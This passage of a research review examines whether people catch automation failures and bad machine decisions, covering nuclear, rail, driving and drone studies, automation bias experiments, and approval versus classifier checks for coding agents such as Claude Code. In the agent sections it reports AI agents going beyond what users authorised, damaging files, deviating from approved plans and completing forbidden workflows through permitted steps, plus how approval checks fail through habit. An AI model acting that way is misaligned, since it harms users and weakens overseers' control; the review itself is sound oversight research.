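where *C* is the number of pairs of systems that the two rankings put in the same order, and *D* is the number they put in opposite orders. For example, three drone settings make three pairs. If performance improves with each increase in automation, τ is 3/3 = 1. If the highest setting gives the best performance but the middle one gives the worst, two pairs agree and one does not, so τ is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. A negative value means that the results tend to fall as automation rises.

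The averages across the experiments were:

| Measure | Experiments with data | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

All four averages are in the predicted direction. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.51 means that the more automated of two systems gives the better performance about 75% of the time, and a correlation of −0.34 means that it gives the worse performance about 67% of the time. The correlations don't show how large the differences are, since an operator who takes two seconds longer to find a fault could get the same rank as one who never finds it.

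Results varied a lot between experiments. Five of the nine with data on failures found worse performance with more automation. Workload fell in six experiments, rose in two and showed no relation to automation in four. Situation awareness fell in five, rose in two and showed no relation in four. The researchers counted errors, such as following wrong advice from the machine, as signs of poor awareness, so some of the apparent link between low awareness and poor responses to failure may come from this definition.

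The trade-off was strongest in six experiments that compared automation of analysis with automation of selection. More automation was correlated with better performance while the automation worked (0.68) and worse performance after it failed (−0.90), plausibly because people who still choose the action have to keep up with what is happening. If so, an operator would be better prepared for a failure if the drones only labeled shapes on roofs than if they also chose where to drop their packets.

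This boundary is useful for designers, but there is little evidence for it. The individual results suggest that only two of the six experiments measured performance after a failure, and members of Manzey's group ran both. The researchers also found no "medium" degree of automation that brought benefits without risks. They recommended that people keep some part in both selecting and carrying out actions if taking over by hand is a serious concern.

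Only three of the 18 experiments used experts, which Wickens and colleagues accept was an obvious weakness.

### Nuclear crews

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the prediction with licensed operators in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. Eight crews each worked through four scenarios with a computerised procedure system. They carried out the procedures manually in one scenario, and the system did progressively more of the work in the other three.

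Each scenario began with a roughly half-hour test of the pressure relief system, during which one relief valve stuck open. A disturbance followed, such as a leak or a pump failure. The reactor then shut down automatically, which activated the relief system again. The crew had to close another valve quickly to prevent a loss of coolant.

The degree of automation had no significant effect on the crews' workload or on how well they dealt with the stuck valve. Contrary to the prediction, their situation awareness rose with automation, possibly because the procedure system gave them more time to look at the rest of the plant.

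*Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning) presents this experiment alongside three others from the same research programme. In a 2002 experiment in a French simulator, automated procedures made routine work more efficient but did not affect performance after a failure. However, most participants were engineers rather than licensed operators, they worked alone, and they did not have to use the procedure system. In a 2009 experiment, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power. The researchers identified 17 occasions when operators had probably lost track of the plant, but experts who examined these occasions did not find the expected decline in performance.

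The remaining study, from 1998, raises a problem with the prediction. Three experts had classified six realistic scenarios by level of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to check the classification against records of how often and how long the automatic devices ran, and how often people did the work instead. They could justify almost any classification, depending on which formula they used. A designer can't apply a prediction about the effects of more automation if nobody can establish which of two real jobs is more automated.

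### Was it a fair test?

Wickens and colleagues complained that in the nuclear study, the valve failed while the automated assistant kept working. They had several other objections, including that the study did not measure routine performance, so it could not show whether automation helped the crews when nothing was wrong. This seems a serious gap, because the study measured only one side of the predicted trade-off.

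They also thought that eight crews might be too few. The concern is reasonable, because an ordinary comparison of two settings with eight crews has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is larger than one standard deviation, the usual measure of how much results vary. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation as reliably would take about 34 crews. Jamieson and Skraaning responded by adding data from two more scenarios. They still found no effect on response time or task performance, and reported that this larger analysis had a 94% chance of detecting one, though that figure depends on how large an effect they were looking for.

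Another objection concerned how the researchers measured situation awareness. After each scenario, the operators rated how important various plant readings had been, and the researchers counted how often the ratings matched those of experts. Wickens and colleagues pointed out that an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that pausing a realistic scenario to ask questions would disrupt the work, and that no measure of awareness is well validated for this kind of plant. They also noted that the meta-analysis had accepted some very indirect measures. Both sides are probably right about each other's measures, so the rise in awareness is weak evidence against the prediction.

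The operators' opinions supported Wickens. With more automation, they reported that it was harder to work with the procedure system and to stay involved. Jamieson and Skraaning suggested that the operators may simply have been unfamiliar with the system. But even if performance did not suffer, a designer would want to know that experienced operators found the system harder to work with.

### What counts as a failure?

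The stuck valve kept the procedure system from continuing, because the next step required all the relief valves to be closed. Whether this counts as a failure of the automation depends on the definition of "failure".

In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson argue that researchers define "automation failure" too narrowly or too broadly. If a drone's height sensor sticks at 50 metres and the software, working correctly, flies the drone into a roof, then under a narrow definition only the sensor has failed, not the automation. They propose separate categories for faults in the automation itself, such as a programming error, and faults that arise from its connections to other equipment, such as the drone's sensor. Another category covers breakdowns between the automation and its user, such as when the software switches to a mode the operator cannot see.

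Fifteen commentaries followed. One critic accepted most of Wickens's objections to the nuclear study but thought the stuck valve was representative of many real automation failures. Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, proposed another classification and argued that operators care about which functions they have lost, whatever the cause. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) places more emphasis on what the machine shows its users, because accidents can also happen when automation works as designed.

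A broader definition makes experiments more realistic, but the lumberjack prediction may not hold for every kind of failure. If the plant breaks down while the assistant keeps working, more automation could well help the crew find the fault. If the assistant gives wrong instructions, a crew that has stopped checking them could perform worse. Researchers therefore need to test these failures separately, but so far they have concentrated on a few kinds. A review of driving research in the same exchange classified 93 cases of automation failure and found only two studies in which the failure came from the automation's connections to other equipment.

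Laboratory failures are also unusually random, so participants can learn how often the software fails but not when to expect a failure. An experienced drone operator might know that the cameras do badly at dusk and watch them more closely then, which could make experts less vulnerable than students. But experiments often include several failures in one session, and people detect later ones better than the first. The nuclear crews met a stuck valve in all four scenarios, so it may have surprised them only once. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the crews had not simply learned the answer, since some never found the solution or did not apply it consistently.

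### Trains around a closed platform

Rail signallers decide where trains go and in what order. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson observed six signallers from a large London signal box, each with at least five years' experience there. The signallers used a training simulator with three systems that are common on British railways. Halfway through each 30-minute session, the researchers closed a platform at a busy station. The signallers rated their workload from 1 to 9 every two minutes, and the simulator scored their performance against the timetable.

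| Degree of automation | Workload before the closure | Workload after the closure | Performance for the whole session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low: the signaller sets every route | 4.40 | 5.52 | 75% |
| Medium: trains follow preset paths unless the signaller changes them | 3.31 | 4.37 | 82% |
| High: software sets routes from the timetable and resolves conflicts | 1.77 | 3.69 | 85% |

With high automation, the signallers' workload rose by 1.9 points after the platform closed, versus about 1.1 points with the other systems. They suddenly had to route trains around the platform by hand, and Balfe and colleagues think they also had to work to regain their situation awareness. Even so, their workload stayed lower than with the other systems, partly because the software kept routing trains elsewhere.

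With high automation, the signallers spent an average of about six minutes in every 15 sitting back and watching the screens, compared with about 20 seconds when they set every route themselves. They spent much less time doing this after the closure. They also placed electronic markers on signals to stop the software from sending trains that way. The markers are mainly a safety device, but signallers often use them to control the software indirectly.

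These results support the first half of the lumberjack prediction, since automation improved performance and reduced workload for experts. They provide less evidence about the second half. Each session had only one performance score, which would not have shown a drop after the closure. Balfe and colleagues did not measure situation awareness, because they knew of no validated measure for signalling. The software also kept working, although signallers could not rely on its decisions during the disruption.

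The results also cast some doubt on the value of the most advanced system. Its average score was not significantly higher than the medium system's, and two of the six signallers did better with the medium system. But scores were most consistent with the most advanced system, which might matter more to a railway than a slightly higher average.

### Drivers who look away

Most drivers of partially automated cars have no special training in supervising a machine. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies with 1,482 participants. The cars had SAE level 2 features, so the driver still had to watch the road. Nineteen of the studies took place on real roads and 22 in simulators.

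Mental workload was almost the same in partially automated and manual driving, with an average difference of 0.04 standard deviations, well within the range of chance. Supervising the car may therefore be about as demanding as driving it. The result differed somewhat between measures. Drivers responded slightly more slowly to test signals in the automated mode, which could mean a higher workload, but some researchers think boredom can also slow responses.

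The change in where drivers looked was clearer. They looked at the road less, and at the instrument panel and other things more, by an average of 0.51 standard deviations. This matters for safety even if the driver feels just as busy, because a driver looking at a touchscreen may not see that the car has missed an obstacle.

Drivers also did more side tasks, such as texting or using the radio, but mostly in simulators. The increase was 0.76 standard deviations in three simulator samples and a statistically insignificant 0.11 on real roads. People may take more risks when they cannot crash, so simulator studies could overstate the increase. Vasta and Biondi also found signs that studies were less likely to be published if they found no effect on workload or side tasks, but no such signs for studies of where drivers looked.

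The review left out studies that examined only how drivers take over from the car. Its results therefore show that drivers pay less attention to the road while the automation works, but not how much worse they respond when it fails.

### Students and experts

In laboratory tasks, the trade-off seems real on average, though it varies a lot between experiments. Designers of similar tasks for people with little training can expect more automation to help until it fails, and automating the choice of action calls for particular care.

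The evidence for expert work is less complete. The signallers did better with automation, and the nuclear crews did not get significantly worse at handling a fault, but neither study measured the whole trade-off. In another study, 20 experienced air-traffic controllers tended to perform worse with an unreliable aid than without one, but the difference could easily have been due to chance (*p* = 0.14).

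Even experts can lose track of what automated systems are doing. In one list of 26 aircraft accidents and incidents that involved automation, 58% included problems of this kind. But the list leaves out flights on which the crew noticed a fault and dealt with it, so it can't show whether more automation makes failures worse overall.

A rescue service should test its own operators before it lets the drones choose where to search. It could compare the operators' routine performance with and without the drones choosing, then make the software fail without warning, at a different time and in a different way for each operator. The first failure is the most informative because operators will be more alert afterwards. A service with a dozen operators could not reliably measure a modest effect, but it would learn something important if three of them failed to notice that all the drones had gone to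 the same street.

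## Do people catch a machine's bad decisions when their approval is required?

Making a drone wait for its operator's approval before every drop improves safety only to the extent that the operator refuses bad drops. If the operator approves nearly everything, people on roofs wait longer for their supplies and get little protection in return.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when other available information shows that it is wrong. Someone who follows a wrong suggestion makes a *commission error*, for example by approving a drop onto what is plainly a tarpaulin. Someone who misses a problem because the machine did not point it out makes an *omission error*, which resembles the complacency of people who monitor a reliable system. Requiring approval can prevent only commission errors, because a drone that overlooks a survivor sends no request.

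### A flight simulator with an unreliable assistant

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) presents the classic experiment on automation bias, which Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes in detail. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. Half of them also had an automated aid, which announced events such as a gauge entering its red zone and told them how to respond. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

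Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although they could have seen the mistake by glancing at the gauges or map.

The aid still improved the students' results, from about 84 correct responses to 89. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events the aid handled properly and about six fewer on the other 12. If mistakes on those 12 events were more than about 1.8 times as harmful as mistakes on the other 88, the students would have been better off without the aid.

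Excessive trust does not fully explain these errors. The students thought the aid's accuracy was about 82%, but it was actually 94%. Those who made more errors tended to agree that the aid let them offload responsibility for the task.

Skitka then tried several remedies on 144 other students. Adding a second crew member made no significant difference, nor did telling students they must verify every instruction or displaying the word "Verify" beside each one. Explaining the two types of error reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but had no effect on omission errors. A rescue service should therefore not expect a second operator or a written reminder to check to reduce errors much.

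### Doctors, annotators and cadets

People with relevant training can also follow bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI assessed six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. About 70% did. The researchers had inserted serious errors into the advice for one group, and that group did significantly worse than the other. Because both groups had access to advice, the trial does not show whether the physicians offered the flawed advice would have done better with none.

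The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated data with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work, or when they had a favourable attitude to AI. Approval requests have the same weakness, because approving takes one key press and refusing often means working out what to do instead.

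People can also reject a machine's good decisions. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public. The cadets followed incorrect advice from an AI in 3.9% of cases and the public in 9.0%, but both groups ignored correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. An operator who refuses good drops leaves people without supplies, so a high refusal rate does not by itself show good judgment.

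Differences in participants may explain some of the differences between studies. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. The four without it all had experts do tasks that matched their own work. Of the nine with evidence of bias, five used paid online workers with no stake in the task, while the three that gave experts realistic tasks found much weaker evidence.

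### One dangerous command among routine requests

Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked the user for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. On most individual and team plans, the default is now "auto mode", in which a classifier (a language model that judges each action) blocks actions that look dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that compared the classifier with human approval.

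A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. The testers knew it was an evaluation but not which behaviour the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one routine approval request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous ran. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier stopped 89% of them.

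| | Classifier stopped it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If each command had needed approval from both the tester and the classifier, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. This is only 0.6 percentage points more than the classifier stopped alone, and it would have required people to answer every request.

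A second check is most useful if it catches what the first one misses. The testers stopped about 15% of the commands that the classifier caught, but only 5% of those it missed (6 of 116). If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have stopped about 16 of the 116. Some commands were probably hard for both the testers and the classifier to recognise as dangerous.

Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Fatigue and habit are the obvious explanations, but each tester saw only one dangerous command. Unless its timing was random, some of the decline could be because the testers who reached 50 requests were the ones who clicked fastest. Shorter sessions would not solve the problem, since about five in six testers approved the command even early on. Interrupting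 an approver this unreliable is rarely worthwhile, by the earlier calculation of when a machine should ask.

### How far the result applies

Anthropic was testing its own product and published the result in an article announcing the change that the result supports. The testers were also not working on their own projects. A developer who could lose a week's work has more reason to read a command than a tester does, so 13.6% may be too low for careful professionals.

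The experiment also does not report how often the classifier wrongly blocked commands. A classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100% on the same test. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from the company's employees' work. That version also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

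When dangerous actions are rare, most of a classifier's refusals can be false alarms even if it seldom stops harmless actions. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and the classifier stops 89% of dangerous actions and 0.4% of harmless ones. In 10,000 actions, it would stop about nine of the ten dangerous ones and about 40 harmless ones, so about four in five refusals would be mistaken. This may be tolerable, because Claude usually finds another way to continue after a refusal.

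Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, and the two groups may have been doing different work, so the classifier may not account for the whole difference.

People did much better in an independent experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant as it handled a day of emails and travel. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these.

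Several differences could explain the gap between 59.6% and 13.6%. Yan's requests described each action in plain language, there were only 18 of them, and more than a third deserved a second look. In Anthropic's test, a single dangerous command appeared among many routine ones. Real work is closer to Anthropic's test in this respect, although a real user would know the project better. Yan's figure also reflects more than error detection, because a participant who approved the unrequested $12 travel insurance may have wanted it.

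In another of Yan's groups, a model approved some actions and referred the rest to the user. It referred all seven unrequested actions, but participants approved them 46% of the time. A classifier that refers suspect actions to a person can therefore lose much of its benefit. In the calculation from Anthropic's table, by contrast, either check could stop a command.

Yan also let a third group write rules in advance about spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each rule. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140, so the rules settled few decisions beforehand. They then approved 67% of the unrequested actions that reached them, compared with 40% in the group that approved everything individually. This comparison is less reliable than the others because Yan recruited some of the rule-writing group later.

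### Approving a plan or approving each step

Claude Code can also present a plan and wait for approval before it starts work. Anthropic reports that, in ordinary use, users refuse 39% of plans but only 3% of requests to carry out a single action.

These figures do not show that people find more mistakes in plans than in single commands. A user may reject a safe plan because they prefer another design. Most single commands are routine, and if 97% of them were harmless, an ideal reviewer would approve 97%. The experiment with planted commands is better evidence that inattention is part of the explanation.

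A plan is also closer to what users know about. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and estimated that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. When users are asked to approve a single command, they have to judge the part of the work they have mostly left to the agent.

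An approval request may not contain the information people need to catch a bad decision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 31 of them, the approval request was uninformative, often because it showed a command but not its effect. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. In 80 reports, including some of those 31, users had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session.

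*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) adds that an approval request may not contain the information needed to judge the action. For example, sending a report to a supplier is harmless unless the agent copied customers' addresses into it three steps earlier. A person who sees only the last request cannot tell whether this happened, however carefully they read it.

Reviews of plans can be superficial too. For *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners. Six skimmed plans or otherwise rushed the review, and five had accepted plans they did not fully understand. One said that repeated confirmations had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". The researchers then built a tool that let developers edit a plan and question its assumptions. In a test with 16 developers, those using it commented more on how the software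 should behave and how to verify it, but their reviews took longer.

Approving a plan also does not guarantee that the agent will follow it. Felder and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly 17,000 runs in which agents frequently deviated from the plans they were given. Yet Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) and found that the developers relied heavily on the plan as an accurate account of what the agent had done.

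A person could reasonably approve the plan and have a classifier check each action, then decide personally on anything irreversible or outside the plan. For the drones, the operator would approve the search area and the rules for dropping packets, then individually review only the drops near power lines. Checks partway through a task can also save time. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), such checks reduced completion time by 13.5% compared with a single check at the end, and 81% of the 48 participants preferred them.

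The case for this arrangement rests more on what people can judge than on measured results. To test it properly, researchers would have to plant dangerous steps in plans, as Anthropic's vendor did with commands, and count how many people stopped them.

### What users do as they gain experience

Many users stop approving individual actions as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) studied Claude Code when manual approval was still the default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. On the scale that names autonomy levels after the user's role, these users had moved from approver towards observer.

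Experienced users in the study also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

Most turns were too short to need much supervision, with a median of about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes in the autumn of 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Because the rise was steady and didn't jump when new models came out, Anthropic thinks growing trust and more ambitious tasks contributed to it, along with better models.

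Claude also stopped on its own to ask for clarification, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it asked more often than users interrupted it. The most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches, which accounted for 35% of stops, while 11% were to get approval or confirmation. These questions may help more than routine requests because they concern choices the user has an opinion about, though the study could not establish whether Claude asked at the right moments.

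To look beyond its own coding product, Anthropic sampled nearly a million actions from its public interface, through which other companies' software uses Claude. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and 0.8% of the actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible. Human involvement was lower for complex tasks (67%) than for simple ones (87%).

Claude made these classifications and sometimes detected a person who was not there, so the true share with human involvement is probably lower than 73%. The low share of irreversible actions is reassuring, although the sample still contained about 8,000 of them. The low share also suggests that people could review every irreversible action without getting so many requests that they stop reading them.

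### Active monitoring or habit?

Anthropic interprets the rise in both automatic approvals and interruptions as a sign that users change strategy with experience, from checking each action beforehand to letting Claude work and stepping in when something goes wrong. If so, users can stop approving each action without giving up control.

The reasons for the interruptions make this less certain. Users interrupted to provide missing technical context or corrections in only 32% of cases. In another 17% they interrupted because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much, and in 7% because they had received enough help. If these proportions also hold for experienced users, they corrected Claude or gave it missing information in only about 3% of turns.

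A higher rate per turn may not mean more interruptions for the same amount of work. In Anthropic's June study, a novice's prompt led to about five actions and an expert's to about 12. Expertise in a task is different from experience with Claude Code, but if experienced users' turns were longer in the same proportion, they would have interrupted about once per 133 actions (9% of turns with 12 actions each), compared with about once per 100 for new users (5% of turns with five actions each).

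Interviews also give little evidence that people actively monitor agents. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed in mid-2025 rarely watched an agent while it worked and mainly checked the results afterwards. Most never looked at its reasoning unless prompted. But they usually gave agents small tasks, so there was often little to watch.

The best evidence that approval becomes a habit comes from reviews of code that agents had submitted to public software projects. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 reviewers through 11,429 reviews. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between reviewers' earliest and latest reviews. Reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most. Approval of code written by people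 fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality, and the agents received updates during the study. If the code got better, reviewers would have had good reason to approve more of it and comment less. The change was also small, at a quarter of a standard deviation. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on permissions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving rather than growing trust.

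Both explanations are probably true of some users, but even active monitoring may not catch much. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants ran tests and inspected an agent's output, but did not produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although they found defects much more often on some than on others. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) also found that people missed small but important errors when they read a record of an agent's steps.

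Interruption rates cannot show whether people catch a machine's bad decisions, because they do not show how many errors went unnoticed. Researchers could test this better by planting imitation dangerous commands in the real projects of experienced users who had agreed to take part, then counting how many the users stopped before the commands would have run. A rescue service could test its operators the same way by occasionally sending them a request to drop a packet on an empty roof.

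## When does a human-machine team do better than its members?

In many experiments, a person and a machine together did worse than the better of them would have done alone. Researchers disagree about why, and about whether a machine can be a member of a team at all. The reason to combine them is that each may have something the other lacks. After a flood, a drone can scan far more roofs in an hour than its operator can, but the operator knows which streets the boat crews have already cleared, so together they should find more survivors than either would alone.

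### Teammate or tool?

Hughes and Habli point out in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (2026) that many papers use the definition of a team from a 2022 review by O'Neill and colleagues. It requires people and machines to depend on each other for their work and its results, and to pursue a common goal. The machine must also have at least some autonomy and a distinct role, and the people must recognise it as a member. A drone that chooses which streets to search and changes its route when a boat arrives might qualify if the crews accept it, but one that only holds its altitude would not.

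*Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Lyons, Sycara and colleagues, 2021) sets further requirements. The machine must have the ability and authority to act when it needs to, and it must communicate so that people can understand what it is about to do. People and machine must also depend on each other and share a *mental model*, a similar understanding of the task, of each other's strengths and of who does what.

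Lyons and colleagues use the example of a fighter pilot to illustrate the difference between a tool and a teammate. The pilot relies on the autopilot without hesitation because it does a predictable job that is easy to check. The same pilot would probably recoil at flying a dangerous mission with an autonomous drone in place of a human wingman. Nobody can check a wingman's every move in combat, so the pilot has to believe that the wingman will help when it matters. Lyons and colleagues think people can work this closely with a machine only if they draw on the social habits they use with each other.

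Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass argued in 2007 that robots would fail as teammates. Robots lack humanlike mental models and a sense of self, they argued, so people may distrust them and reject them from the team. They preferred to look for other ways of organising people and robots. Shneiderman also rejects the idea of computers as teammates. He worries that it leads designers to imitate people instead of using the different abilities of computers, such as sensing things that people can't.

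Some of this disagreement is about what to call the machine. A drone that announces its next move is easier to work with whether its operator thinks of it as a colleague or as equipment. But the choice of word can affect how people behave. An operator who thinks of the drone as a colleague may assume it will notice when a plan no longer makes sense.

The word "team" covers such different arrangements that it is hard to tell whether teams work. Hughes and Habli sorted 54 experiments on "human-AI teams" by how the members depended on each other, who led and how they communicated. They found five main types, but eight experiments fitted none of them. In 18 of the experiments, the person's job was to accept or reject a machine's recommendation. One experiment had a guard and a face-recognition program decide whom to let into a building, while another had two people and an AI take reconnaissance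 photographs from the air, so the results of one may not apply to the other. *Same Team Label, Different Evidence* (2026) adds classrooms and clinics to the list of things that researchers call teams, and warns against pooling their results.

### Designing for interdependence

In co-active design, Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues derive three requirements from the dependence between people and machines. Partners need to be able to observe each other's relevant state, predict what the other will do, and direct each other when necessary. A drone's operator, for example, should be able to see that its battery is low, predict that it will fly home at 20%, and send it to a nearer landing spot. The requirements apply in both directions, so the drone also needs a way to find out that the operator has sent a boat to the same roof.

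To apply the method, designers divide a task into steps and list the abilities each step needs. They then rate how well each partner could do each step alone, and whether the other partner's help would be required or could make the step faster or more reliable. These ratings determine what the partners must be able to observe, predict and direct.

Johnson's group used the method in the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest for robots that could help after disasters. According to *Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* (2017), the 23 teams in the June 2015 finals controlled humanoid robots from a distance over degraded communications, and each team had to develop its own way of doing so. One task was to open a valve by turning a wheel. For a robot with the abilities in the second column, which are invented for illustration, a simplified analysis might look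 like this:

| Step | The robot alone | How the operator can help | What the design needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the valve | Often fails to pick it out | Recognises it easily (help required) | The robot sends a picture, and the operator marks the valve on it |
| Walk to the valve | Usually succeeds, but sometimes misjudges the ground | Spots bad footing (more reliable) | The robot shows its planned steps before moving, and the operator can change them |
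| Grip the wheel | Reaches it, but can't tell a good grip from a poor one | Judges the grip from a picture (more reliable) | The robot shows its hand from close up and waits, and the operator can adjust the grip |
| Turn the wheel | Succeeds | Adds little | The robot reports how far the wheel has turned, and the operator can stop it |

The poor connection makes this division of work more attractive. An operator who steered every joint would be helpless whenever the link slowed down, but marking the valve takes one short message, after which the robot can plan its steps without further help. The robot is bad at locating the valve, so it can use its skill at walking and turning only after a person has marked it.

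Johnson's team won the contest's virtual round in 2013 and came second in the finals. These results are weak evidence for the method, because the team also had very good walking software and skilled operators. The method's ratings are also the designers' estimates, which can be wrong. If the robot is worse at judging its footing than the designers think, they may leave out the preview that would have prevented a fall.

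### Measuring abilities, interactions and results

Researchers can evaluate a team by measuring its members' abilities, how they interact and what they achieve together. Abilities are the easiest to measure. For example, a rescue service could show the same 100 pictures separately to a drone's software and its operator, then count how many each labels correctly.

One measure of interaction compares how often team members *push* information (offer it before anyone asks) with how often they *pull* it (ask for it). A navigator who sends 30 useful messages unprompted and answers 10 requests has a ratio of three to one. Good teams tend to push more than they pull, because members anticipate what the others need.

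Lyons and colleagues describe an experiment that used this measure with three-member crews flying a simulated drone. In some crews, a program took the place of one person. These crews performed as well as crews of human novices, though worse than crews with an expert. They also pushed less information. This difference in communication, which performance alone would not have shown, suggests a weakness that could matter when something unexpected happens. In a related experiment, crews with a program did respond more slowly to changes.

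The best measures of a team's results depend on every member's contribution. In the game Team Space Fortress, one ship lures a fortress into firing, which opens its rear shield, and a second ship shoots it from behind. The score is the number of fortresses destroyed, so even an excellent shooter scores badly with a partner who won't risk acting as bait. Human players who adapted to a new partner scored better. A program trained only with copies of itself could therefore have trouble with people who play differently.

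Language-model agents leave written records, which make interaction easier to study. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) traced who contributed what while scientists and a team of agents ran experiments. About half of all decisions drew on another participant's input, and between 59% and 68% of corrections involved more than one participant. The scientists and agents were clearly working together, but judging whether this improved the experiments requires a comparison with what each could have done alone.

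### How 90 becomes 87

A team has *complementarity* if it performs better than its best member would alone. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines complementarity for a particular task, set of cases and way of working together, so an operator and a drone might together outperform either one alone in daylight but not at dusk.

Suppose a machine labels 90 of 100 pictures correctly. A person reviews its labels and corrects six of the ten errors, but also changes nine correct labels to wrong ones. The team labels 90 + 6 − 9 = 87 pictures correctly, three fewer than the machine alone.

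The person may seem to have done well, having caught 60% of the errors and spoiled only 10% of the right answers. But there were nine times as many right answers to spoil. If *a* is the machine's accuracy, *c* is the share of its errors that the person corrects and *o* is the share of its right answers that the person overturns, the team's accuracy is

*a*(1 − *o*) + (1 − *a*)*c*.

The team is more accurate than the machine alone only if (1 − *a*)*c* > *ao*, where *a* is the machine's accuracy, *c* is the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *o* is the share of its right answers that the reviewer overturns. If the machine is 70% accurate, a reviewer who corrects 60% of its errors can overturn up to about 26% of its right answers before making the results worse. The limit falls to 6.7% with a 90% accurate machine and 0.6% with a 99% accurate one. Reviewers therefore have to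 become much more selective about overruling machines as the machines improve, or they will make the results worse.

If the person would have labelled 80 pictures correctly alone and the team gets 87 right, the machine has raised the person's score by seven. Researchers call this *augmentation*. On these figures, a hospital that only compared its doctors with and without an AI could report a success. If it also tested the AI alone, it would find that the AI was more accurate without the doctors.

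Accuracy also gives every error the same weight. The team would be better than the machine, even with an accuracy of 87, if each mistake the person caught would have done more than one and a half times (nine divided by six) as much harm as each mistake they introduced.

There is a limit to what any team can gain by choosing between its members' answers. In the example, the person and the machine are both wrong about four pictures, so perfect choices would give a score of 96. If the person had been wrong about all ten of the pictures that the machine got wrong, perfect choices would have given 90 and a second opinion would have been useless. What matters is that the members make different mistakes, and that somebody or something can tell whose answer to use. (A machine that learns to defer tries to do the second part itself.)

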